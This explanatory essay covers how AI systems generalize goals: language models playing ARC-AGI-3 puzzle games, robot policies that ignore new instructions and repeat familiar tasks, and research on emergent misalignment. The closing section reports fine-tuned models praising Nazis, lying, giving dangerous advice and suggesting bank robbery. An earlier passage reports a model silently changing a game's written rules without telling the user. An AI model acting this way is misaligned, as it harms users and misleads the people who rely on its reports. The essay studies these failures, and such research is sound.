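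OpenAI then investigated why its model had done so badly and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead of cutting it, the score on the public games nearly tripled to 38.3%, and the model wrote only about a sixth as much text. This result does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Opus 5, whose 30.2% came from the harder private games.

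The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the benchmark's designer, François Chollet, accepted such settings as fair because OpenAI had not developed them for these games and any customer can use them. The foundation still rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark. It had found that their benefits did not carry over to other games. A harness built by outside researchers raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

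Since September, the foundation has tested models both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with notes alone and 99.9% with the model's reasoning kept. In a run with the reasoning kept, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected even a model that could finish the games to need much more exploration than people.

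The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which does not list the harness used. Its GPT-6 score is the one obtained with the reasoning kept, so the newer models' scores probably were too. Smaller and cheaper models are still far behind. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%.

### A false Breakout and a lucky win

A model's written reasoning can show how it interpreted a game, which a low score does not. The ARC Prize Foundation reviewed 160 replays for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May. Both models had scored under 0.5%. The foundation wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 does not normally return its reasoning, so the foundation used a separate run in which the model was encouraged to explain itself.

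Although the designers had removed every picture with a familiar meaning, the models often mistook an unfamiliar game for one they knew, such as Tetris, Sokoban or even CoinRun. GPT-5.5 inferred from a visual resemblance that ls20, a game about key combinations, was Breakout. It used its actions on things that made sense only in Breakout, and scored zero.

In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions while falsely believing that a click teleports the active character. The level could be won despite this mistake. The second level required the player to push things and match shapes. By then Opus had turned its false belief into a rule that it should click each target to fill it, and it never recovered.

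As with the coin, two theories fitted the first level equally well, and only the next level distinguished them. But the CoinRun agent no longer learned from reward after training, whereas Opus could see that its clicks weren't working. Opus kept clicking anyway, so its main problem was how it revised its initial guess, rather than the guess itself.

The most common failure was learning what the controls did without working out the goal of the game. In a game called cd82, Opus noticed within six actions that one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint, but it never concluded that it should use these actions to recreate the pattern in the top left corner.

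Opus tended to commit to a theory too soon, while GPT-5.5 mentioned more of the right ideas but did not act on them. In a game with mirrored movement, for example, GPT-5.5 correctly identified the mirroring but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

### People and models thinking aloud

People also compare new games with old ones. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked players to think aloud as they played the 25 public games. They kept the recordings of 144 completed games from 64 people and collected 250 published runs by language models, 100 of which used no special harness.

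The researchers listed 354 rules in the games and added code to record when each first took effect. They then used a language model to judge when the player first understood each rule, based on the player's speech or written reasoning. They checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 97. Most of the comparisons below use 119 winning runs by models with harnesses that helped them store what they had seen or write the rules as a program.

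| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Rules understood before they first took effect | 4.0% | 7.3–11.3% |
| Runs with an analogy to something outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| Runs with a rough description of a rule, without exact details | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Information-seeking actions without a particular hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| False conclusions accepted | 15 | 593 |
| False conclusions later corrected | 11 | 451 |

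One person playing a maze-like game identified a green end point as the goal well before reaching it, and headed for it. People can apparently infer a goal from core knowledge and some experience of mazes, even when nothing in the picture has a fixed meaning. Another person thought an object was a teleporting pipe like those in the Mario games, and dropped the idea when the game did not respond as expected. Models compared one game to peg solitaire and another to Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours.

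Models anticipated rules more often than people did, but both groups understood the great majority of rules only after seeing them take effect. On average, models recognized a rule 24 actions after it first took effect, compared with 91 for people.

When the models were unsure what a level's goal was, they named at least one specific possibility on 79 of 83 occasions, while people did so on 36 of 57. This fits how the two groups explored, since people more often clicked on something just to see what would happen.

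Liu and colleagues point out that models write down claims that anyone can check, while people leave many of their beliefs unspoken. The models' 593 false conclusions therefore do not show that they were wrong forty times as often as people. People later corrected 73% of their false conclusions and models corrected 76%, but nearly all the players in this comparison won, and both groups leave out players whose errors kept them from finishing. The researchers also could not control which models the harnesses used or how much computing time they got, and they treat all these comparisons as descriptive.

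The runs that the models won contained 142 errors with no recorded correction. The models may have corrected some of these, but it seems that a model can finish a whole game with a false belief about it, as Opus 4.7 did with a single level.

### Changing the words

The grid games contain no words, so they can't show how much language models normally rely on names. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, studied this with 35 games whose complete rules are written in a logical language. They gave each model the rules and a sequence of five moves, and asked for the resulting position. They then replaced names such as "cell" and "capture", left the games otherwise unchanged, and tested the models again. The table gives the share of positions the models got exactly right.

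| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% | 59% | 39% | 13% |
| Random strings | 64% | 41% | 8% | 6% |
| Numbered terms | 58% | 43% | 8% | 1% |
| Unrelated words, such as "chair" | 52% | 31% | 1% | 0% |

All four models lost accuracy. With random strings in place of the original names, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about an eighth fewer correct answers and GPT-OSS gave four fifths fewer. On a measure that gives credit for partly correct positions, Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better with the random strings. Świechowski and colleagues call the overall loss mild, which is fair for the best model but not for the two weakest.

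Unrelated words were the worst choice on this strict measure for every model. The researchers suspect that the words' ordinary meanings get in the way, much as people did worse when the pictures in a game meant the opposite of what they seemed to than when there were no pictures. The results allow a similar break-even calculation. If names fit a game in a share $f$ of cases and mislead in the rest, Gemini 2.5 Pro gets

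$$0.734f+0.523(1-f)$$

of the positions right, which is better than its 64.3% with random strings only if $f$ is above 57%. For GPT-OSS, the threshold is 17%, because it depends so much more on names that make sense.

In other tests, names hardly mattered. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built a text adventure called Hero's Journey, in which a player has to work out from earlier travellers' stories which weapon or ritual defeats a guardian. A hidden rule about the guardian's traits determines the answer. Replacing meaningful names with nonsense did not change GPT-5.4-mini's performance, and Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better with nonsense names on the weapon tasks.

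Even so, some of the models' successes in Hero's Journey did not come from finding the rule. Models often stated the rule incorrectly for tasks they had performed fairly well. In one type of task, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS did best when there were too few stories to determine the rule, and their success closely tracked what they could have achieved by copying a weapon from the stories. With a few more stories, copying worked less well and the models' performance fell. Seven people who tried a sample of the tasks did better on average than the strongest model, but the group was too small for more than a rough comparison.

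A game can also look different while keeping the same moves and outcomes. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe as a game in which players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9 and win by being first to hold three that sum to 15. If the numbers are arranged in a magic square, the winning triples are its rows, columns and diagonals, as in tic-tac-toe. A harder disguise adds 5 to every number, so the winning sum is 30. Another presents the game as a story about crossing a river in three jumps.

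The researchers tested six small and mid-sized models on these disguises. No disguise hurt all six, and every model avoided a drop on at least one. Adding 5 to each number lowered GPT-5 nano's share of optimal moves from 88% to 79% and GPT-OSS's from 90% to 78%. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 99.5%, and the other three improved. The story lowered the scores of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5, which had both improved with the larger numbers.

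The models often recognized tic-tac-toe in the simpler disguised versions and named it in their reasoning. But on the version with larger numbers, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite chose an optimal move 99% of the time while naming the game in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. It probably did not need to recall tic-tac-toe to play well, though a model can recognize a game without naming it. Rada and Lisý did not test the disguised versions on the strongest models, which already played ordinary tic-tac-toe almost perfectly.

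New names and disguises leave a game's rules familiar. *Mars* (2024) goes further by changing the terrain, how characters behave and what a player needs for each task, so that the world departs from common sense. In a hypothetical world of this kind, a player might get stone from trees and have to eat before sleeping would help. Liu and colleagues recommend this approach for future tests because players can predict some of the grid games' rules from experience.

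### Better guesses or better corrections?

The rise in scores during 2026 has two possible explanations, apart from changes in the harness. Newer models may start with better priors about such games, or they may be better at testing their guesses and dropping false ones.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. Such training could have improved the model's priors, but there is no direct evidence that it happened. The ARC Prize Foundation does believe that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks, which consist of static puzzles on coloured grids. One of Google's Gemini 3 models used the same mapping from numbers to colours as those puzzles, although its prompt didn't mention it.

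Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 had improved much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making its first move, but it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar puzzles. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that the result on a single unusual game could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that the gains on Witness were broad, but still found them far smaller than those on ARC-AGI-3.

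The case for better testing and revision starts with a comparison of the two harnesses. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with notes alone and 98.0% when the harness kept its reasoning. Priors can't explain that difference, because the model has the same weights, and so the same priors, in both harnesses. Liu and colleagues found a likely reason in the public games. With only notes, the model later abandoned 55 of the 221 rules it had understood, compared with 4 of 132 when its reasoning was kept.

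Memory also explains only part of the improvement. Even with its reasoning kept, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, while two months later GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the harder ones. The model itself had improved, though the scores don't show how.

Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small solved 81.7% of the static puzzles in the foundation's second benchmark, which come with examples, but scored 2.6% on the games, where the player has to act to get evidence. The harness may have lowered its score on the games, as it did GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the gap suggests that good priors about patterns in coloured grids do little for a player who can't collect and use evidence.

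The strongest models also do things that look like systematic testing. When Astra could run its own programs, it wrote one to navigate a maze with guards, others to model combat and patrols, and another to check its predictions against what it observed. This resembles the explicit rule learning of EMPA and TheoryCoder, but nobody had designed the model's language for these games. In *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, Opus 5 revised its ideas in a more ordinary way. It formed three wrong hypotheses about how to use a magnifying glass and nearly left behind the lantern it needed, then corrected itself and finished the game in 76 turns. A perfect game takes 48.

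Better revision probably explains a large part of the gains, because the earlier models often failed by keeping a bad theory or forgetting a good one. But a good prior makes revision easier. A player choosing among five plausible rules needs fewer observations to settle on one than a player choosing among a thousand. Either better revision or a better prior could therefore explain why models inferred rules sooner after encountering them.

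A game like *Mars* could help separate the two. If the November models mainly have better priors, they should lose much of their advantage when common sense is wrong. If they mainly revise better, they should make more mistakes at first and then catch up. The renamed games are a weaker version of this test, and those experiments used older or smaller models than the ones that completed ARC-AGI-3.

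### Games that people had to be able to solve

The models were playing games that fit human priors. If fewer than two of the ten testers solved a game, its designer watched recordings of where people got stuck and changed the unclear rules. A game with a goal that most people misread, like the one with the princess and the hidden rewards, would have been unlikely to get through this process. This means $f$ in the earlier break-even calculation is close to 1 by design. A score near 100% shows that a model can find goals that a fair number of people also find.

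A player also cannot succeed for long by pursuing a proxy goal in these games. A level ends only when the player meets the designer's condition, so pursuing anything else uses up actions without ending the level. The games include no case where the designer wanted something that the win condition left out. The ARC Prize Foundation notes that the goals are closed-ended and the rules involve no chance, unlike much of the real world.

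Świechowski and colleagues found a case of this by accident. The written rules of a farming game were missing two rules, so players lost their other goods whenever they bought or grew something new. When the Gemini models worked out the next position, they silently let players keep the goods. This broke the written rules but was almost certainly what the game's author intended. Gemini 2.5 Pro could also point out the missing rules when the researchers asked. The same common sense would produce the wrong result if the author had meant the goods to disappear, and a user who didn't ask would not know that the model had changed the rules.

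People can foresee some of the models' errors by reading their reasoning. Anyone who had read Opus 4.7's theory about teleporting could have predicted trouble on the second level of ka59. But such predictions are harder to make with the harness in which models play best, because the reasoning it retains for GPT-6 Astra is hidden even from the testers. When Astra wrote notes, Liu and colleagues found evidence that it had understood the rule for 78% of the rules it could have met, and it completed 12 of the 25 public games. When its reasoning was retained, they found such evidence for only 41% of the rules, but it completed all 25 games.

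## Robot policies that are told what to do in words

In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, robots given a new instruction in a familiar scene mostly repeated what they had done there in training. They did this even though the instruction told them the goal, which players of the grid games have to discover. If a robot can already recognize tomato sauce, an instruction to fetch it should identify the intended goal even in an unfamiliar kitchen.

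### From captioned pictures to movements

A vision-language-action model starts as a vision-language model, which has learned from large collections of images and text to answer questions about pictures. Engineers then train it on robot demonstrations, each of which pairs an instruction with camera images, the robot's joint positions and the movements that followed. The model learns to predict the next short stretch of movement. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from the company Physical Intelligence. A network with 4 billion parameters processes the images and words, and a smaller network, the action expert, converts the result into 50 steps of movement at a time.

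The resulting language-conditioned policy has semantic priors about far more things than any set of robot demonstrations contains. In CoinRun, CLIP only gave the agent a score for how well the screen matched a sentence. Here the pretrained network is part of the policy, so what it learned about the meanings of words could directly affect what the robot does.

### When the picture gives the instruction away

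People who record demonstrations often set up a scene and repeat one task in it. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LangForce* that the image then reveals the instruction, because a cabinet in view almost always means "open the cabinet". If $v$ is the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action, Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi(a\mid v,\ell)=p(a\mid v)\,\frac{p(\ell\mid a,v)}{p(\ell\mid v)}.$$

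The first factor is how often demonstrators take this action in such a scene, and the fraction is the difference the instruction makes. If every image goes with exactly one instruction, the top and bottom of the fraction are both 1, and $p(a\mid v,\ell)$ collapses to $p(a\mid v)$. The same point can be put in terms of information:

$$I(\ell;a\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v).$$

Once the image is known, the instruction can add at most as much information about the action as the uncertainty that remains about the instruction. This limit is about 3.3 bits when a scene has ten equally likely tasks and zero when it has only one.

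The formula describes the training data, and a policy trained on that data could still learn to use the words. "Do what the instruction says" and "do what people do in this scene" fit such data equally well, just as "seek the coin" and "go right" did, so which one the policy learns depends on its inductive bias. There are reasons to expect that bias to favour the image. A demonstration contains many different images but only one sentence, and the model typically receives hundreds or thousands of units of visual input for a few dozen units of text.

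To test how much instructions matter, Lian and colleagues trained a policy without them. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy trained with instructions. They then tested on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In three of its four suites, each scene has only one task, and the policy without instructions scored between 86% and 99.6%. In the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share a scene. The policy with instructions scored 97.4% there, while the one without scored 9.8%, about what a robot would get by choosing one of the ten tasks at random.

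The researchers also trained a policy without instructions on two varied collections of real demonstrations. The policy fit the demonstrations fairly well but almost never succeeded in the unfamiliar scenes of a simulator called SimplerEnv.

These results show that a policy can pass most of the familiar tests without using the instruction, but not that ordinary policies ignore it. The policy trained with instructions clearly used them in LIBERO-Goal, where it needed them, and the corresponding policy in SimplerEnv succeeded 55.2% of the time. A more direct test is to change the instructions given to a policy that was trained with them.

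### Another instruction in the same scene

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how robot policies respond to changes in their instructions. When a language model reworded the instructions, for example by calling a plate "the flat surface used for holding food", the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, an openly available policy, fell from 97.1% to 81.5%. Moving the camera caused a much larger drop. The smaller drop doesn't show that the policy understood the paraphrases, because on one suite of tasks it did about as well with a blank instruction. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, or made similar swaps, success fell almost to zero, and the robots usually carried out the original task.

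Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this more fully in *When Vision Overrides Language*. They wrote 50 new, feasible instructions for familiar LIBERO scenes and recorded how often each policy completed the new task and how often it completed the old one. π0 and π0.5 are predecessors of π0.7.

| Policy | Usual instruction | No instruction | New instruction: new task done | New instruction: old task done |
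|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The two studies conflict on which tasks need the instruction. Fei and colleagues report that blank instructions seriously hurt OpenVLA-OFT only on the suite of long tasks. Fang and colleagues found that it still scored 85% on that suite but only 10% on LIBERO-Goal. Fang and colleagues' result is more convincing because it fits the explanation and nearly matches what Lian and colleagues found with a different policy.

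Rewording is a weak test of whether a policy follows instructions, since a policy that ignores them will perform the same however they are worded. According to *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), π0.5 scored 84.6% on LIBERO-Plus overall but completed only 13.2% of Fang's new tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a newer policy succeeded on 83.9% of the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus, but cautions that the comparison doesn't demonstrate an understanding of all language variations.

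Training on more paraphrases has the same weakness. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations with varied scenes, camera angles and wording. Its overall score rose by 11.6 percentage points, but the demonstrations reused the original tasks and movements, so they did little to train the policy to rely more on the instruction.

### Knowing what a thing is and going to it

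A robot that fetches soup when someone asks for tomato sauce might not know what tomato sauce looks like. Fang and colleagues tested a related possibility by removing the object used in each scene's original task and repeating the new instructions from one suite. Averaged over the three policies, the gripper touched the right object 64% of the time, up from 39%, and the success rate rose from 20% to 40%. The policies could therefore often find the right object but went to the familiar one when it was there.

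Tests on a real robot arm gave a similar result. After training on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and at most one of each alternative, π0.5 sometimes chose the wrong can among Coke, Sprite and Fanta, which have the same shape and need the same movement. It picked up a cube, which was not in these demonstrations, in five of ten attempts. In four of the five failures, it did what it had learned to do in that scene instead.

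Fang and colleagues also found a way to strengthen the effect of the instruction without retraining the policy. They compute one movement from the image and instruction together and another from the image alone, and exaggerate the difference:

$$a=a_{\text{image}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{both}}-a_{\text{image}}).$$

Suppose the image alone suggests moving 10 centimetres to the left, and adding the instruction changes this to 8. Setting $\omega=3$ triples that 2-centimetre change, so the robot moves 4 centimetres to the left. When a separately trained policy supplied the image-only movement, π0.5's success rate on the new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and the rate at which it completed the old task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. The separate policy received no instructions, so it can't have supplied the meaning of the words. π0.5 must already have had some relevant knowledge that was affecting its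 movements too little.

So a policy can have a human-like concept of a cube without pursuing cubes when someone asks for one. Pretraining on images and text can supply the concept, but for the policy to learn to pursue what the word names, training also needs cases where the word changes which action is right. In the experiments with agents that predicted explanations of a reward, by contrast, the explanations named the feature that the agents then followed.

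### Is it the wrong goal?

Fetching the soup when asked for tomato sauce is best classified as goal misgeneralization, because the demonstrations were correct and the robot skilfully completes a task nobody requested. In some cases it also meets the condition that a little tuning would be enough to correct the behavior. After tuning on two demonstrations of putting a cup in a basket, π0.5 succeeded at this task in eight of ten attempts, up from none.

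π0.5 seems to have been pursuing an object, because it still tended to go for the familiar one when Fang and colleagues shuffled the objects on the real table between attempts. A robot that was only replaying a memorized movement would be closer to what Langosco's team call a device. Fei and colleagues found that success dropped sharply when they moved the target object, and concluded that the policies had learned positions instead of what the objects were. That may well be true of some policies in LIBERO, where the layouts vary little.

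Other errors are capability failures. Moving the camera cut π0's success rate from 94.2% to 15.8%, although the instruction stayed the same. In at least a quarter of attempts on Fang's new instructions, π0.5 completed neither the new task nor the old one. It touched the right object more than twice as often as it finished the new task, which suggests that it sometimes had the right target but lacked the skill to complete the task.

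The two kinds of failure can need different remedies. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes a method that makes policies much less sensitive to visual changes but leaves their language score low.

### Making the words matter

LangForce, the method Lian and colleagues propose, adds 64 learned tokens to the model's input and lets only these pass information to the action expert. The model processes its input in order, so tokens between the image and the instruction can reflect only the image, while tokens after the instruction can reflect both. Training uses both arrangements and teaches the policy to predict the demonstrated movements from each. It also increases

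$$\log p(\ell\mid v,H)-\log p(\ell\mid v),$$

where $H$ is the activity of the tokens that saw only the image. This rewards the model when its representation of the action makes the instruction easier to predict than the image alone does. If the image already determined the exact wording, a perfect predictor would have nothing to gain, so the method presumably relies on some remaining uncertainty. When the robot acts, it uses only the second arrangement.

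LangForce raised the success rate in SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%, and on the 24 tabletop tasks from 47.8% to 52.6%. With LangForce, a real robot picked and placed the right vegetable in 97 of 120 attempts, compared with 71 for the same kind of policy without it. With a block of an unfamiliar colour, the robot succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts with LangForce and 2 without it.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *APT* that training the action expert can damage the vision-language model's knowledge of language. The action expert usually starts with random weights, quickly learns to act from the image, and passes back training signals that cause the damage. To prevent this, they first pretrain the action expert on images and movements alone, leaving the vision-language model unchanged. They then add layers that bring in the instruction, and train everything together.

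The first stage includes no instructions, so the policy cannot learn to ignore them there, even though it is trained to act without them. The action expert is then already competent when instructions are introduced. In a simulated pick-and-place test, adding this stage raised success with unfamiliar objects from 56% to 84% for otherwise similar policies.

Xu and colleagues also compared several policies on LIBERO-PRO, another altered version of LIBERO. One set of tests swaps the positions of objects but keeps the instruction. The other asks for a different object in the same scene. Averaged over the four suites, the success rates were:

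| Policy | Objects in new positions | Instruction names another object |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT | 27% | 28% |

LangForce did much better than π0.5 when the instruction changed and worse when the objects moved. Xu and colleagues suspect that it relies so heavily on language that it underuses visual input. If so, strengthening the role of language partly replaced errors in following changed instructions with errors in handling moved objects. APT improved on both, but it still failed nearly three times out of four.

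Lian and colleagues regard better data as the more fundamental solution. They recommend recording scenes where several tasks are possible, which is the robot counterpart of moving the coin. The results for π0.7 also support this view. When Ai and colleagues trained it without the fifth of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, it did substantially worse at new tasks. Removing a random fifth did much less harm.

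They also tested π0.7 on instructions that contradict its training. The demonstrations always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and the robot had to put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin. π0.7 did this far more successfully than π0.5 and its successor π0.6. In another test, it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although every demonstration moved food from the fridge to the microwave. This worked well only with a second model, which turned the instruction into a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The picture may help because it shows the goal as an image, a kind of input these policies already rely on.

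π0.7 succeeds at many familiar tasks more than 90% of the time and at new ones about 60–80% of the time. Its training data are so varied that the researchers can't always tell which tasks are really new.

### A game that comes with a manual

In the game MESSENGER, the player needs written instructions because the characters' roles change from game to game. On a 10 by 10 grid, the player has to collect a message from one character, deliver it to another and avoid an enemy. A short manual gives each character's role in sentences such as "The ferry chasing you is an enemy". In the next game the ferry may have the message, so the player can't decide whether to approach it just from knowing what a ferry is.

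Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, trained an agent that learns to predict how the game will develop and practises inside those predictions. It matches each character to a sentence using the character's symbol and the way it moves. If $p_i^t$ is the character's position at time $t$ and $p_a^t$ the agent's, the movement measure is

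$$D_i^t=\frac{p_i^t-p_a^t}{\lVert p_i^t-p_a^t\rVert}\cdot\frac{p_i^t-p_i^{t-1}}{\lVert p_i^t-p_i^{t-1}\rVert}.$$

This is 1 for a character moving directly away from the agent and −1 for one moving directly toward it. An earlier agent, Dynalang, also used language to predict the game but had no explicit way to link sentences to characters, and it almost never won unfamiliar games.

Nguyen and Lee's agent won all the unfamiliar games in the easiest stage, where the best earlier agents won 88%. In the hardest stage it won 35%, compared with 32% for the best earlier agent. It also beat an earlier world-model agent in all three tests of a related game and, unlike that agent, didn't need expert demonstrations.

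The exception is a stage where every training game has one character that chases, one that flees and one that stands still. The new agent won 97% of unfamiliar games with that combination but only 52% of games with other combinations, such as three chasers. On those other combinations, an earlier agent with a mechanism against accidental links between characters and roles won 76%, and another earlier agent that had practised on easier stages won 95%.

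Nguyen and Lee suggest that their agent is not protected against such biases in the training data. Because the three characters always moved differently in this stage, the agent could also have learned to match sentences to them by movement alone. It would then be unable to tell them apart if all three were chasers. So even a game designed to require reading can leave part of the manual unnecessary.

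### General language models at the controls

A language model that controls a robot without further training on demonstrations has no chance to learn this particular shortcut. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) let several general language models control simulated robots, including a humanoid, and a real four-legged robot. The controls ranged from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions.

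Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave language models control of a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. A success rate alone doesn't show whether a model failed because it lacked skill or because it misunderstood the instruction.

Xu and colleagues also compare CaP-X, a related system in which a language model writes a program that calls ready-made robot movements. On the three LIBERO-PRO suites where they report results for both, CaP-X averaged 18% and APT 33%. But CaP-X did about as well when the instruction named another object as when the objects had moved, whereas π0.5 almost always failed when the instruction changed. One would expect this pattern from a system that follows its instructions but often lacks the skill to carry them out, though six averages are weak evidence that CaP-X is such a system.

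### When people ask for something unusual

A pretrained understanding of words favours the intended goal when the policy needs that understanding to fit its training data, as in LIBERO-Goal. It helps much less when each scene has only one task, and ordinary use could hide the problem. If people asked for a scene's usual task 95% of the time, the figures for OpenVLA-OFT imply that the robot would satisfy about 92% of requests. In about half of its failures, it would competently do the usual task instead of the one requested.

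Following the words more closely can also go wrong. Someone who tells a robot to put the dishes in the rubbish bin may have misspoken. The π0.7 researchers meant that instruction literally and counted obeying it as success, but a person helping in the kitchen would probably ask first. An instruction is usually better evidence of what somebody wants than the habits in a dataset, but it can still be wrong.

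Anyone who knows the demonstrations can predict the main error, because the robot will probably do what people did in that scene, but the robot's user may never have seen them. Giving the robot a different feasible instruction in a familiar scene is a better test for this error than running the policy with a blank instruction. The blank instruction is easy to try and would have revealed the problem in OpenVLA-OFT. It would have been less useful for π0, which completed only 18.5% of its tasks without an instruction but still did the old task 45% of the time when Fang and colleagues asked for a new one.

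## Language models that generalize from the meaning of their training

Human writing links ways of behaving with kinds of people. Someone who secretly plants a flaw in a customer's software probably doesn't wish the customer well in other ways, and a language model pretrained on enough text can learn that association. Robot policies often failed to act on what they had learned about words in pretraining, but language models have sometimes extended a lesson about conduct far beyond the examples they learned it from.

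### The same code after a different request

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for a flaw, and the answers did not mention it. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

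The best-known rate of misaligned answers, 20%, is probably too high. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that it comes from eight questions the original team chose because the behaviour was interesting. On the 48 questions the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

The original study had two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on secure programming. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned.

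The second control matters most here because the model learned to produce exactly the same code. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request made the difference, because giving flawed code to a teacher who wants it requires no bad intentions, while slipping it to someone who wants working software suggests malice.

Bayes' rule shows how this could work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds that a programmer is malicious are 1 to 1,000, that malicious programmers put a flaw in every program, and that well-meaning programmers accidentally put one in 5% of theirs. Each flawed program that nobody asked for multiplies the odds of malice by 20, so after three of them the odds are 8 to 1 that the programmer is malicious. If the customer asked for flawed code, both kinds of programmer would supply it, so the odds stay at 1 to 1,000.

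A programmer who always adds flaws but is otherwise kind would fit the code with unrequested flaws just as well as a malicious programmer would. As with the coin, the choice between them depends on the prior, and people who sabotage code but are otherwise kind are presumably rare in human writing.

### Explaining the behaviour away

The control changed the wording of the requests as well as what they implied, so some other effect of the added words might explain the result. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) varied the wording more systematically in *Inoculation Prompting*. They put a short prompt before every training example and left it out of the test. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and so did a prompt describing a model whose code often contains subtle errors. A very similar prompt that didn't mention errors had no such effect.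 The models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, so they had learned the narrow task.

Tan and colleagues think the prompt makes the flawed answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. They think a request for teaching material works the same way.

The method can also separate two features that always occur together, as explanations did for the agents that chose the odd one out. When every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, adding "You always speak in Spanish" during training led GPT-4.1 to answer later questions in English, often still in capitals. The method also depends on what the model already knows. The researchers taught a smaller model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on this association worked only after the model had learned it.

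Even so, an innocent explanation may only restrict the bad behaviour to certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that was presented as teaching material. The models were almost never misaligned on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the researchers surrounded the questions with sentences about preparing a class and "legitimate purposes". Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in the same test. GPT-4o showed almost none of this effect, with 0.3% of answers misaligned.

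Another of their experiments is harder to explain by meaning alone. They trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, with a prompt to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing. Without the prompt, most of the models rarely or never identified as Hitler. But some did so at substantial rates when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters. If the models had responded only to meaning, this prompt should have been among the least likely to make them identify as Hitler, so the wording it shared with the training prompt evidently mattered too.

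### A bad character from pretraining

The leading explanation is that pretraining gives a model representations of many characters, some of them malicious, and that fine-tuning on bad conduct strengthens one of the malicious ones. The main evidence comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Training on bad advice about any one of these subjects caused broad misalignment, and more of it than training on insecure code did. The model trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

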